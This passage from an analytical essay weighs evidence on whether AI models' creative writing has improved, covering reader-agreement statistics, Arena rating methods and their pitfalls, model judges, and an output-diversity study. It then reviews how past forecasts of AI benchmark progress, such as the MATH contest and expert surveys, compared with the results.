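In *Why AI Isn't Getting Better at Writing* (April 2025), the essayist Alberto Romero described the trend as a plateau, though he used to expect AI to surpass people at writing as it had at chess. The unchanged exam essays, the complaints about GPT-5.2 and Lambert's verdict on his chapters all fit this pessimistic view. So does the small gain in form and subtext between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, if those qualities matter most to a serious reader.

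Some evidence also supports the case for slow improvement. Expert judges gave GPT-4's stories more than three times as many passes as GPT-3.5's. Two years later, general readers preferred excerpts by ordinary models to those by trained writers. In a blind New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI-generated passages. However, that majority was narrow, the readers chose to take part, and a different set of passages could have reversed the result.

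Mirowski and colleagues also write that models' apparent skill at creative writing is improving with new releases. But their example is the fine-tuning experiment, in which the improvement came from extra training on an existing model. They add that readers have found unaided model prose inferior to human writing, and they list familiar complaints about cliché, missing subtext and predictable endings. That list comes from earlier research, so it isn't new evidence about the models of 2026.

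The results for the 2023 stories and the 2025 excerpts can't be read as a trend, because the two studies both used expert readers but differed in nearly everything else. The first asked for 1,400 words from a one-sentence plot and compared the result with published stories. The second asked for 450 words from a long brief and compared the result with new work by MFA writers. GPT-4 passed 28 per cent of tests in the first study and the 2024 models won 27 per cent of comparisons in the second, but the similarity is a coincidence and not evidence of a flat trend.

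The only direct expert comparison of successive releases found a clear improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. For later releases, the claim that writing has stagnated rests mostly on the impressions of experienced users, while the claim that it has steadily improved rests mostly on general readers' preferences and on a model with special training. Slow, uneven improvement seems more likely, with little room left to improve correctness and literary prose sometimes getting worse, but the evidence for this is weak after 2024.

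Researchers could get better evidence without much difficulty by repeating the 2025 study's prompted test with GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, using the same brief and new expert readers. Experts in that study chose the ordinary models' excerpts only 27 per cent of the time, so the test has plenty of room to show improvement in a better release.

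## Whether writing quality can be measured well enough to show a trend

A measure of writing quality can show a trend only if its scores mean the same thing from one release to the next. If the 2025 excerpt comparison were repeated with this year's models and a new panel of experts, a higher score could reflect better prose or more lenient readers. Researchers have tried ratings by readers, votes between anonymous answers, scores from model judges and measures of output diversity.

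### How far readers agree

Researchers often report agreement between readers as kappa (κ), which allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means that readers always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two readers each choose between two excerpts, and both options are equally popular overall. Chance agreement is then 50 per cent, so a κ of 0.41 means they agree about 70 per cent of the time, and 0.08 means 54 per cent.

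Chakrabarty and colleagues asked MFA-trained experts and general readers to judge whether ordinary models or human writers had written better excerpts. Agreement (κ) was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers. The experts' κ rose to 0.67 when they judged excerpts from fine-tuned models, so agreement depends on the texts as well as on the readers.

Other panels' levels of agreement differ just as widely. For *RAVEL* (2026), researchers hired 36 people with degrees, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, to score texts written by models. Two of them scored each text, with a κ of 0.71. They may have agreed easily because the texts ranged from poor to good. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), three annotators gave yes-or-no verdicts on the coherence, realism and plot of 50 texts, with an average κ of about 0.22.

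Each of those three still matched the majority verdict 75 to 87 per cent of the time, which the paper treats as evidence of a coherent shared signal. But each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority, so three people tossing coins would each match it 75 per cent of the time. The lower end of the range is therefore no evidence of a shared standard.

Low agreement doesn't make ratings useless, because individual quirks partly cancel out in an average. If r is the reliability of one reader's rating, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k readers:

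k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the experiment on piecemeal instructions, Singh and colleagues measured the reliability of their three raters with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, and found 0.23 for craft, 0.20 for structure and 0.04 for originality. By the formula, reaching a reliability of 0.7 by averaging ratings would take about 8 readers for craft and 63 for originality, which is central to the dispute about chatbots' prose.

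Averaging ratings also assumes that readers want roughly the same thing. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, analysed five sets of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They computed 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, coherence and changes of mood, and trained a small model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, gave most weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about themes, variety of expression and the story's emotional course. Many readers had rated only a few stories, so the estimates of each reader's preferences are rough.

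A panel's average depends on its mix of experts and general readers. In the excerpt study, experts chose the ordinary models' text 27 per cent of the time and general readers 57 per cent. A panel with four experts for every general reader would choose it 33 per cent of the time, and a panel with the opposite mix 51 per cent. A researcher who switched from the first panel to the second between two releases could report an 18-point gain even if the writing had not changed.

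### From votes to ratings

The website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, has collected far more human preferences than any expert study. A user types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. According to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), the site at first used the Elo system from chess, which updates both ratings after every result. With that system, the same votes in a different order give different final ratings, as *GenAI Arena* (2024) explains. Chatbot Arena therefore switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes together. Either way, the difference between two ratings R predicts the vote:

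P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(A) − R(B))/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of votes, and one with a 200-point lead should win 76 per cent. Reward models use the same formula in preference training, apart from the scale. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for creative writing with a rating of 1,525, four points ahead of the next model. With a four-point lead, voters would prefer it to the next model about 506 times in 1,000.

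Only differences between ratings affect the prediction, so adding 50 points to every model's rating would not change it. Suppose a site has two models, rated 1,050 and 950, and keeps the average rating at 1,000. If a new model beats the better of them 64 per cent of the time, the ratings become 1,100, 1,000 and 900. Both old models have lost 50 points, although their writing has not changed.

Ratings on the real site have moved too. *CHARM* (2025) compares the scores of two models on two dates and reports that one gained 43 points and the other 62, which changed the gap between them by 19 points. The models themselves may not have improved. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) promises a public log of changes to the rating method, which should at least help people spot breaks in the series.

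Researchers can stop the whole scale from drifting by fixing one model's rating. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) sets the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1,000 and estimates the other ratings relative to it from 1,795,852 votes. The scale is still not absolute, because the calculation treats a vote of "both are bad" as an ordinary tie, so two terrible stories can have the same effect on the ratings as two excellent ones. Counting the "both are bad" votes separately would not fully solve the problem if, as the paper argues, voters' standards have risen, because the share of such votes could stay level while the writing improved.

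Users' requests can also change. Suppose an old model beat a rival 64 per cent of the time when most requests were for poems, and its developer then withdrew it. A newer model beats the same rival 64 per cent of the time when most requests are for emails. The two models get the same rating, though nobody has compared them on either task. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated withdrawing models while the mix of requests changed, and this produced a completely different ranking. Chess ratings avoid this problem because the rules of chess stay the same.

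A rating also depends on how often voters prefer an answer, not on how much better they think it is. A new release that avoids one small annoyance nearly everyone notices could gain hundreds of points, while a much deeper improvement that only a few voters notice might gain very little. Equal gains in rating therefore do not represent equal gains in quality, which matters when extrapolating ratings.

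Models can also win votes through presentation. To correct for this, in August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group then running Chatbot Arena, added differences in answer length, headings, bold text and lists to its rating formula, treating each as if it were another competitor with its own rating. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also corrects for loading time. Such corrections can take away credit a model deserves, for example when a longer story is better because it has room for its characters.

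Developers can also test several versions privately and release the one that scores best, which favours lucky scores. Arena puts the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes arrive. Arena was defending its own site, but even its estimate is larger than Fable 5.2's four-point lead. A boost of that size would matter much less when comparing releases several years apart.

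### Model judges and automatic scores

A model judge can mark thousands of stories with the same instructions, which avoids a changing panel, but its scores are only useful if they follow readers' opinions. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested this with 200 short stories. People had posted 100 of them on Reddit, and GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 wrote 20 each. Without knowing who or what had written the stories, 115 readers gave 441 sets of ratings, an average of 2.2 per story. They marked 11 qualities from 1 to 5, including originality, surprise and overall creativity. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B marked the same qualities, one at a time.

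Readers rated the creativity of the two groups of stories about equally, at 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the models' stories. Llama gave the human stories 4.90 and every model story the maximum of 5. It also gave the models' stories full marks for originality, fluency, effectiveness, elaboration and value. Under Llama's scoring, a future release could not score higher than GPT-5.2 however well it wrote, and a developer could reach the maximum by producing prose that resembles other models' output.

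Llama could at least distinguish between the human stories, but its marks agreed only weakly with the readers'. Tutone and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. They found a τ of 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

Seven automatic measures did no better. Most of their correlations with readers' ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2. One, the Creativity Index, measures how much of a text consists of word sequences that don't appear in a huge collection of web pages. Earlier research that Marco and colleagues cite found that professional authors score 66.2 per cent higher on it than language models. Yet its correlation with readers' ratings of creativity was only 0.07. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, had a correlation of −0.23 with effectiveness,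 so readers tended to rate predictable stories as slightly more effective. The highest positive correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive sentence structure and elaboration.

None of these is a reliable substitute for readers, though the test put all of them at a disadvantage. Each story had about two readers, so the human ratings are noisy, which lowers any correlation with them. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and the website offered every story in Italian translation as well as English. Tutone and colleagues also used only one judge, an open model from 2024. However, that judge gave every model's story full marks, which noisy human ratings can't explain.

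Other studies found closer agreement.

| Study | Model judge | Readers | Stories | Correlation with readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | Nine students | By one small model | 0.61 to 0.69 (Pearson) |
| Singh and colleagues | Mainly Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra | Three volunteers | By six small models | 0.44 to 0.63 (Spearman) |
| Tutone and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | About two per story | Human stories from Reddit | 0.01 to 0.31 (Kendall) |

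Kendall's τ usually gives lower figures than the other two coefficients for the same data, so the differences are smaller than they look. The studies with more readers per story also had less noise. Another likely reason for the differences is that small models write some muddled stories, which almost any judge can mark down. Singh and colleagues' correlation was highest for structure and lowest for originality. A judge may therefore be useful for detecting bad organisation but much less useful for comparing two leading models, which both write coherently.

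Singh and colleagues also had a judge pick the better-written story in each of 30 pairs, with ties allowed. It agreed with a human reader in only 40 per cent of pairs. When they swapped the order of the stories, the judge kept the same preference in 83 per cent of pairs. A consistent judge can therefore still disagree with readers. But each pair had only one human reader, so some of the disagreement may come from that reader's taste.

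More detailed instructions may not fix this. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well one model could convey a concept to another. The first model labelled texts according to a written rule, and the second tried to reconstruct the rule from the labelled texts alone. The researchers then applied the reconstructed rule to new texts. Models could convey local features, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Larger models may learn to convey features of a whole text, such as whether a story's world is coherent, but the improvement with size levelled off for concepts such as "comic voice". People showed moderate to high agreement on 76 per cent of the concepts that models struggled with, so a judge could follow its rubric consistently and still miss something that readers recognise.

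A model used as a judge can also be biased towards writing by related models. Li and colleagues suspected this when GPT-4o gave its highest marks to its own stories, although those stories scored lower on most measures of novelty. If a tester replaces the judge with a newer model each year, scores may rise because the new judge gives higher marks to the new style.

### Sixty-eight models, three years of answers

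Output diversity is easier to track than quality because measuring it doesn't require judging which text is better. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), a Duke University study, tested 68 models released by 12 developers between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model took the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test, by suggesting unusual uses for ten everyday objects. It also answered 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations with chatbots.

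Another program, called an embedding model, turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar lists. The distance between two answers x and y to the same question was

distance = 1 − cosine similarity(x, y)

Identical lists have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones about 1. The researchers divided the 27 months in which the models came out into nine periods of three months each. They averaged the distances between models from different developers within each period, then fitted a straight line to the nine averages.

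| Test | Distance in the earliest period | Distance in the latest period | Average change per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | About 0.50 | Below 0.40 | −0.0139 |
| Everyday open requests | About 0.34 | Just above 0.32 | −0.0017 |

Patel and colleagues checked whether developers with many models had produced the result by repeating the calculation 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per developer in each period. The line sloped downwards every time. But the fall on everyday requests is only about 5 per cent, and most of it happened from 2025 onwards.

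Asking every model the same questions with the same settings is a strength because it avoids the changing voters and requests of Arena. But each model answered each question only once, so nobody can tell how much a model's answers vary between attempts, or how much of the distance between two models comes from that variation. For example, newer models might each give more predictable answers while their full ranges of ideas stay just as far apart.

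The earliest periods also contain few models, and those models strongly influence the line. Patel and colleagues did not test whether similar length or layout made the answers look more alike. This could matter for the Alternate Uses Task because they treated each list of uses as one text. Some developers may also have trained their models on a competitor's answers. The resulting convergence would be real, but it might not continue at the same rate.

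The fall supports the conclusion that answers from different developers' models have become more alike in meaning, but not Patel and colleagues' broader interpretation that models are becoming less creative. If ten models that once wrote different but clumsy stories about a lighthouse were replaced by ten that all wrote the same excellent one, diversity would collapse, but each reader would get a better story. Similarly, in an experiment that Patel and colleagues cite, people who used AI-generated ideas wrote stories that readers judged better and more creative, but the stories were more alike than those by people working alone.

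High diversity doesn't guarantee quality either. A model could increase its distance from the others by going off topic. Tutone and colleagues compared the sentences within each story and found that more varied stories tended to get slightly lower ratings. Diversity between answers matters to a publisher choosing a hundred stories for an anthology, but it matters little to a person who wants one good story.

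### A measure that could support a forecast

A usable measure would keep Patel and colleagues' fixed questions but have people judge the writing:

1. Write a set of private briefs for stories, essays and whole chapters, and have every release answer each brief several times with the same settings. The repeated answers would also show how varied its writing is.
2. Store all the answers, so that readers can still judge a release after its developer withdraws it.
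3. Show readers old and new texts in the same session, in random order and without labels. If readers have become stricter, they will be stricter with both.
4. Compare each new release directly with several earlier ones and with the same human texts.
5. Report experts and general readers separately, and ask separate questions about correctness, organisation, style and originality.
6. Use a model judge only for qualities on which it has matched readers, and repeat that check for every generation of models.

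The fourth step also helps meet a mathematical condition for calculating Bradley–Terry ratings. According to *CoArena* (2026), a chain of wins and a chain of losses must connect each competitor to every other. If GPT-6.2 Astra won every comparison with GPT-3.5 and there were no models in between, its lead would have no finite value. Intermediate releases that each win some comparisons and lose others make the lead measurable.

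Readers could also give a reason for each choice. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that written reasons help researchers understand and check judgements. The reasons might show, for example, that readers had chosen texts mainly for their length.

The number of comparisons determines how small a change the measure can detect. For n independent comparisons in which readers choose the new release with probability p, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

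1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 400 comparisons and an even split, the margin of error is 5 percentage points either way, and narrowing it to 2 points would take about 2,400 comparisons. If a pair of short stories takes ten minutes to read, 400 comparisons take 67 hours, which is feasible for a developer or a large university. Whole chapters would take several times as long. The comparisons should cover many different briefs, because 400 opinions on the same two stories would be very weak evidence about the releases that produced them.

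When a new release wins nearly every comparison with the older texts, the measure will have little room to show further improvement. Researchers could then add better human writing while keeping the old texts for another year or two, so that the old and new scales overlap.

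## How past forecasts of these gains turned out

Since 2021, people have made many forecasts of AI benchmark scores, some for money. Few are about writing, so the forecasts that have been checked against results mostly cover mathematics, exam questions and coding.

### The MATH contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group had released the MATH benchmark, started a contest to forecast the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. There was $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts, and they gave a probability distribution for each score.

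Such sites typically pay by a proper scoring rule, which means that people do best on average by stating what they really believe. In one common version, a forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened scores

ln(p)

The best possible score is 0. Someone who thinks an event has a 20 per cent chance can expect to score −0.50 by forecasting 20 per cent, −0.64 by forecasting 5 per cent and −0.69 by forecasting 50 per cent.

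The best score on MATH was then 6.9 per cent, and the combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7 per cent. The actual result was 50.3 per cent, far into the upper tail of the forecast distribution. The result on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level, was also far into the upper tail. Forecasters expected 57.1 per cent, and the best model scored about 68. Progress was somewhat faster than expected in understanding video, but somewhat slower in recognising images altered to mislead the model.

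The MATH error was so large partly by luck. Google published the 50.3 per cent result on the forecasts' target date. If it had published a day later, the record on that date would have been about 7 per cent, and the forecast would have been slightly too high. But the same forecasters expected only a little over 50 per cent by June 2025, and models reached that level three years early. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast surprisingly bold.

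Part of the error also came from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution could be. But Eli Lifland, a contestant with a strong forecasting record, thought he would very likely have missed the result even without the limit. The result was even further out in his own distribution than in the combined one. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety could use any distribution, and gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50 per cent by then.

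The next round of forecasts was much more accurate. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He gave a 41 per cent chance to a MATH score no higher than the actual result of 69.6 per cent, and a 66 per cent chance to an MMLU score no higher than the actual result. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, made similar forecasts and did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH within their range but again put far too little probability on the MMLU result. At one point their middle estimate for MMLU was 72.5 per cent, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2 per cent.

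His reasons were less accurate than his forecast. He had listed specific improvements and found it easy to imagine them adding about 14 points, but the real gain was 19. He expected too little from them because he forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data. He also forgot that the next record-holder might have less specialised training than Google's Minerva, the previous one, and this made him expect too much. The new record-holder was trained on 1.5 billion tokens of extra mathematical text, far less than Minerva.

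Steinhardt also had an advantage over the forecasters of 2021, who would have had to foresee that somebody was about to make the method behind Minerva's jump work. That jump had already happened when he made his forecast, so he only had to estimate how far the method would go.

### The persuasion tournament

A larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began in 2022. It encouraged 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) to debate their disagreements. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened in AI.

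| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes in the table are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones, because better language models would make all four more likely. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' forecasts a 1 in 500 chance.

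Under the scoring rule above, the superforecasters' Olympiad forecast of 2.3 per cent scores −3.77 and the experts' 8.6 per cent scores −2.45. If no AI had reached the gold standard, the scores would have been −0.02 and −0.09. The experts' forecast had the better expected score if the true chance in 2022 was above about 5 per cent. One gold medal can't establish that chance, but the other three rows make a very low figure harder to defend.

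The superforecasters erred partly because they missed the same jump as the Hypermind forecasters. In the opening stage, when many of them may not yet have heard of Minerva, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that the MATH score would exceed 55 per cent by 2024. They raised their forecasts in the final stage. The experts' final median for 2024 was 80 per cent, much closer but still too low.

The experts' more accurate forecasts about AI don't prove that they understood progress better. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts also expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the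 actual figure was 0.01 million. These were different experts, but the results would be consistent with specialists tending to be optimistic about their own field, and AI happening to be the field where optimism was right.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. It may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

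This result supports trend extrapolation, but the support is weaker for chatbots than it looks. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple rules predict both well. The comparison also covers energy and weapons as well as AI, so it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the rise in MATH scores.

### A year when the median was right

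Around the start of 2025, the online publication AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
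| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, even though the score had to rise a long way. One explanation is that the forecasters were unusual. Most found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and 73 per cent had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such people would be less inclined to doubt a rapid rise.

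But the forecasts' accuracy doesn't seem to have come from a belief in fast progress. Respondents who expected such machines only after 2030 gave lower forecasts for FrontierMath and scored slightly better over the five benchmarks, though their better scores could be due to chance.

The forecast horizon was only a year, which must have made the task easier than forecasting the Olympiad three years ahead. But the short horizon can't be the whole explanation, because the 2021 MATH forecast had a horizon of less than a year and was still badly wrong.

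The final median forecast was close to the eventual result partly because people who answered too early to know about OpenAI's o3 model offset people who made too much of it. OpenAI announced o3, a successor to o1, while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2 to about 24 per cent. The median forecast was around 30 per cent below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10 per cent above it afterwards.

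The same group's forecast for Cybench over the same year was 20 points too low, which supports this explanation. A few dozen respondents explained their reasoning, and Epoch AI noticed that some had judged the benchmark to be hard instead of extending its trend. Others thought companies would hesitate to publish high cybersecurity scores for fear of scrutiny.

FrontierMath's 40.7 per cent also involved some luck. The final result was Epoch AI's measurement, but the 24 per cent starting point was OpenAI's own measurement of o3, and Epoch AI's highest was 18.7 per cent. The benchmark's developers have since had to deal with errors in many of its problems. The forecasters predicted the published score very well, but that isn't quite the same as predicting how good models would be at mathematics.

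### Forecasts that were too fast

One forecast that was too high came from the Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey. In May 2025, he expected FrontierMath scores to go clearly above 50 per cent by the end of the year, and he later wrote that even 75 per cent had not seemed unreasonable. About three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, and he assumed that models would master the easier levels before the harder ones. But models could sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem by an informal argument while failing easier ones. He also thought he had put too much weight on o3's jump.

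The survey's respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified for a similar reason. Some argued that scores usually rise quickly to near the maximum once they start to climb, and so forecast close to 90 per cent. On RE-Bench, a few forecast scores above 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the highest possible score.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) provides the broadest check on whether forecasts were too high or too low. The foundation Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions in 2019, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasters, who could win prizes, showed no overall bias, but they underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures, such as technology companies' share prices.

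Prieto doubted that all these measures were informative about AI. One question measured the computing power of the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in any six months depends on conference deadlines. Still, the results make it unlikely that the forecasters were just pessimists. When they were too optimistic, they were often far off, with the outcome below the 10th percentile of their distribution more often than between the 10th percentile and the median.

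Between 2021 and 2025, forecasts of mathematics benchmark scores were more often too low than too high. The same may be true of forecasts about research mathematics. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81 per cent, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent. The Riemann proof followed about a year later, though a mathematician chose the approach.

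Adding a fixed amount to a new forecast to correct for this past bias would be risky, because forecasters learn from the same record. In 2022, the superforecasters were more doubtful than the experts. By spring 2026, their median date for AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability was 2028, while the experts' was 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The AI Digest's respondents had already swung quickly from expecting too little progress to expecting too much.

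### How wide the range should be

Some of the AI Digest's respondents gave 80 per cent intervals, which should contain the result about four times in five. Across the five benchmarks, the share that did ranged from 70 per cent (Cybench) to 87 per cent (SWE-bench Verified), and it was 76.5 per cent for FrontierMath. Of all 684 intervals, 81 per cent contained the result, almost exactly the share expected.

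That figure is based on only five results, all from one year, so it is less reliable than the number of intervals suggests. The 132 people who forecast FrontierMath, for example, were all forecasting the same event. Only 58 per cent of intervals included the actual combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was nearly double the median forecast of $16 billion.

The failures of 2021 and 2022 suggest the shape of the range matters as much as its width. As an invented example, suppose the best score on a benchmark rises by 10 points in three years out of four, and by 40 in the fourth because of a new method. The most likely gain next year is 10 points, but a range meant to cover 90 per cent of outcomes must extend to 40. A symmetrical range around 10 would either miss the jump or include a large fall that nobody expects. Lifland said he would probably have given more weight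 to high MATH scores if Hypermind had let him combine two distributions.

It is hard to predict when new methods will arrive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of chatbots suddenly getting better at adding large numbers when they wrote out their working. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, and it is not yet clear whether better forecasting methods would help.

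A jump is more likely over a longer horizon. At the invented rate of one year in four, the chance of at least one jump in three years is 1 − 0.75³, or 58 per cent. A forecaster could reasonably treat a new method as unlikely but possible over one year, but over three years it is more likely than not. The superforecasters, who gave 2.3 per cent for the Olympiad, seem to have assumed that no new method would appear.

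Evidence on whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate is thin, however. Prieto found no clear difference in accuracy between questions looking less than a year ahead and those looking about two years ahead. In the MATH contest, accuracy depended far more on whether a forecast was made before or after Minerva than on how many months ahead it looked. Short-range forecasts can therefore still be inaccurate, and few forecasts looking more than three years ahead have reached their target dates.

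### Forecasts about writing

The only long series of dated forecasts about writing comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 15 per cent of the people it reached responded, and everyone was offered $50, regardless of accuracy. The researchers estimate that half the respondents took 16 minutes or less.

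In 2023, each respondent considered four of 39 tasks. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible, and the others gave the chance that it would be feasible in 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent.

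*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the full wording of the tasks and reports how the answers changed. Longterm Wiki gives two dates from the 2016 survey, and IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) gives the 2023 estimate for writing a bestseller.

| Task | Forecast date | Change from 2022 to 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
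|---|---|---|---|
| A high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 (2016 survey) | About one year closer | Met three or four years early |
| A novel or story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list | 2049 (2016 survey); about 2030 (2023 survey) | About six years closer | Too soon to judge |
| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | By 2033 (2023 survey) | About three years closer | Very probably met |
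| Routinely finding and proving theorems fit for top journals, without help | After 2033 (2023 survey) | None | Disputable |
| Solving a long-standing open problem without further human input | After 2033 (2023 survey) | New in 2023 | Arguably met |

The clearest result is for the essay, which the 2016 respondents expected AI to be able to write in a decade. ChatGPT could do it after about six years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. If so, even optimistic researchers overestimated how long this would take.

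It is hard to judge whether models have completed the mathematical tasks. The Olympiad gold and the research results of 2026 strongly suggest that a leading model could match the best Putnam entrants, but they are not Putnam results. The open-problem task rules out further human input, so the Riemann proof may not count. OpenAI's October results are more likely to count, since nearly all came from a simple prompt. The theorem task also requires a model to decide which theorems are worth proving, but people had posed most of the famous problems long before.

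The bestseller forecast is hard to judge for a different reason. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible when a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, whether or not any laboratory tries. If no chatbot novel reaches the list by 2030, a supporter of the forecast can say that nobody tried, and if one does, a critic can credit an editor or the publicity.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in the roughly 16 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Among respondents asked to give a number of years, the forecast for writing a bestseller moved closer by more than the forecast for any of the other 31 tasks in both surveys. Of the four repeated tasks in the table, it was also the only one whose change was clearly larger than chance. The forecast for publishable theorems did not move. Since then, models have produced hundreds of research results, while experienced users still complain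 about the chapters that models write. Researchers seem to have taken fluent text as a sign that long fiction was near and to have seen no similar sign for mathematics. The bestseller forecast may still prove right, but its large shift was not a reliable signal of which skill would advance next.

The dates depend heavily on the format and wording of the question. For machines that can do every task, people asked to give years answered 17 years on average, while people asked to give probabilities answered 34. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. A forecast of "about 2030" for a bestseller could easily have been several years earlier or later if the question had been asked differently.

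AI Impacts published a fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. It had collected the answers in December 2024, so they were already more than 18 months old, as Portfolio pointed out in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The response rate was 10 per cent. The forecast date for machines that can do every task had moved from 2047 to 2042. The published summaries give no dates for essays, novels or theorems, so they add no evidence about forecasts of writing.

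The school essay is therefore the only writing forecast with both a date and a clear result, and it mainly tests correctness and organisation. Romero and Lambert, if anything, expected chatbots' prose to improve faster than it did, but neither gave a number or a deadline, so nobody can score their expectations alongside the MATH forecasts. One essay milestone that came earlier than forecast and a few disappointed expectations are too little evidence to show whether forecasts of better prose tend to be too slow, as those for mathematics were, or too fast.

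## Fitting a curve to past releases and reading the next one from it

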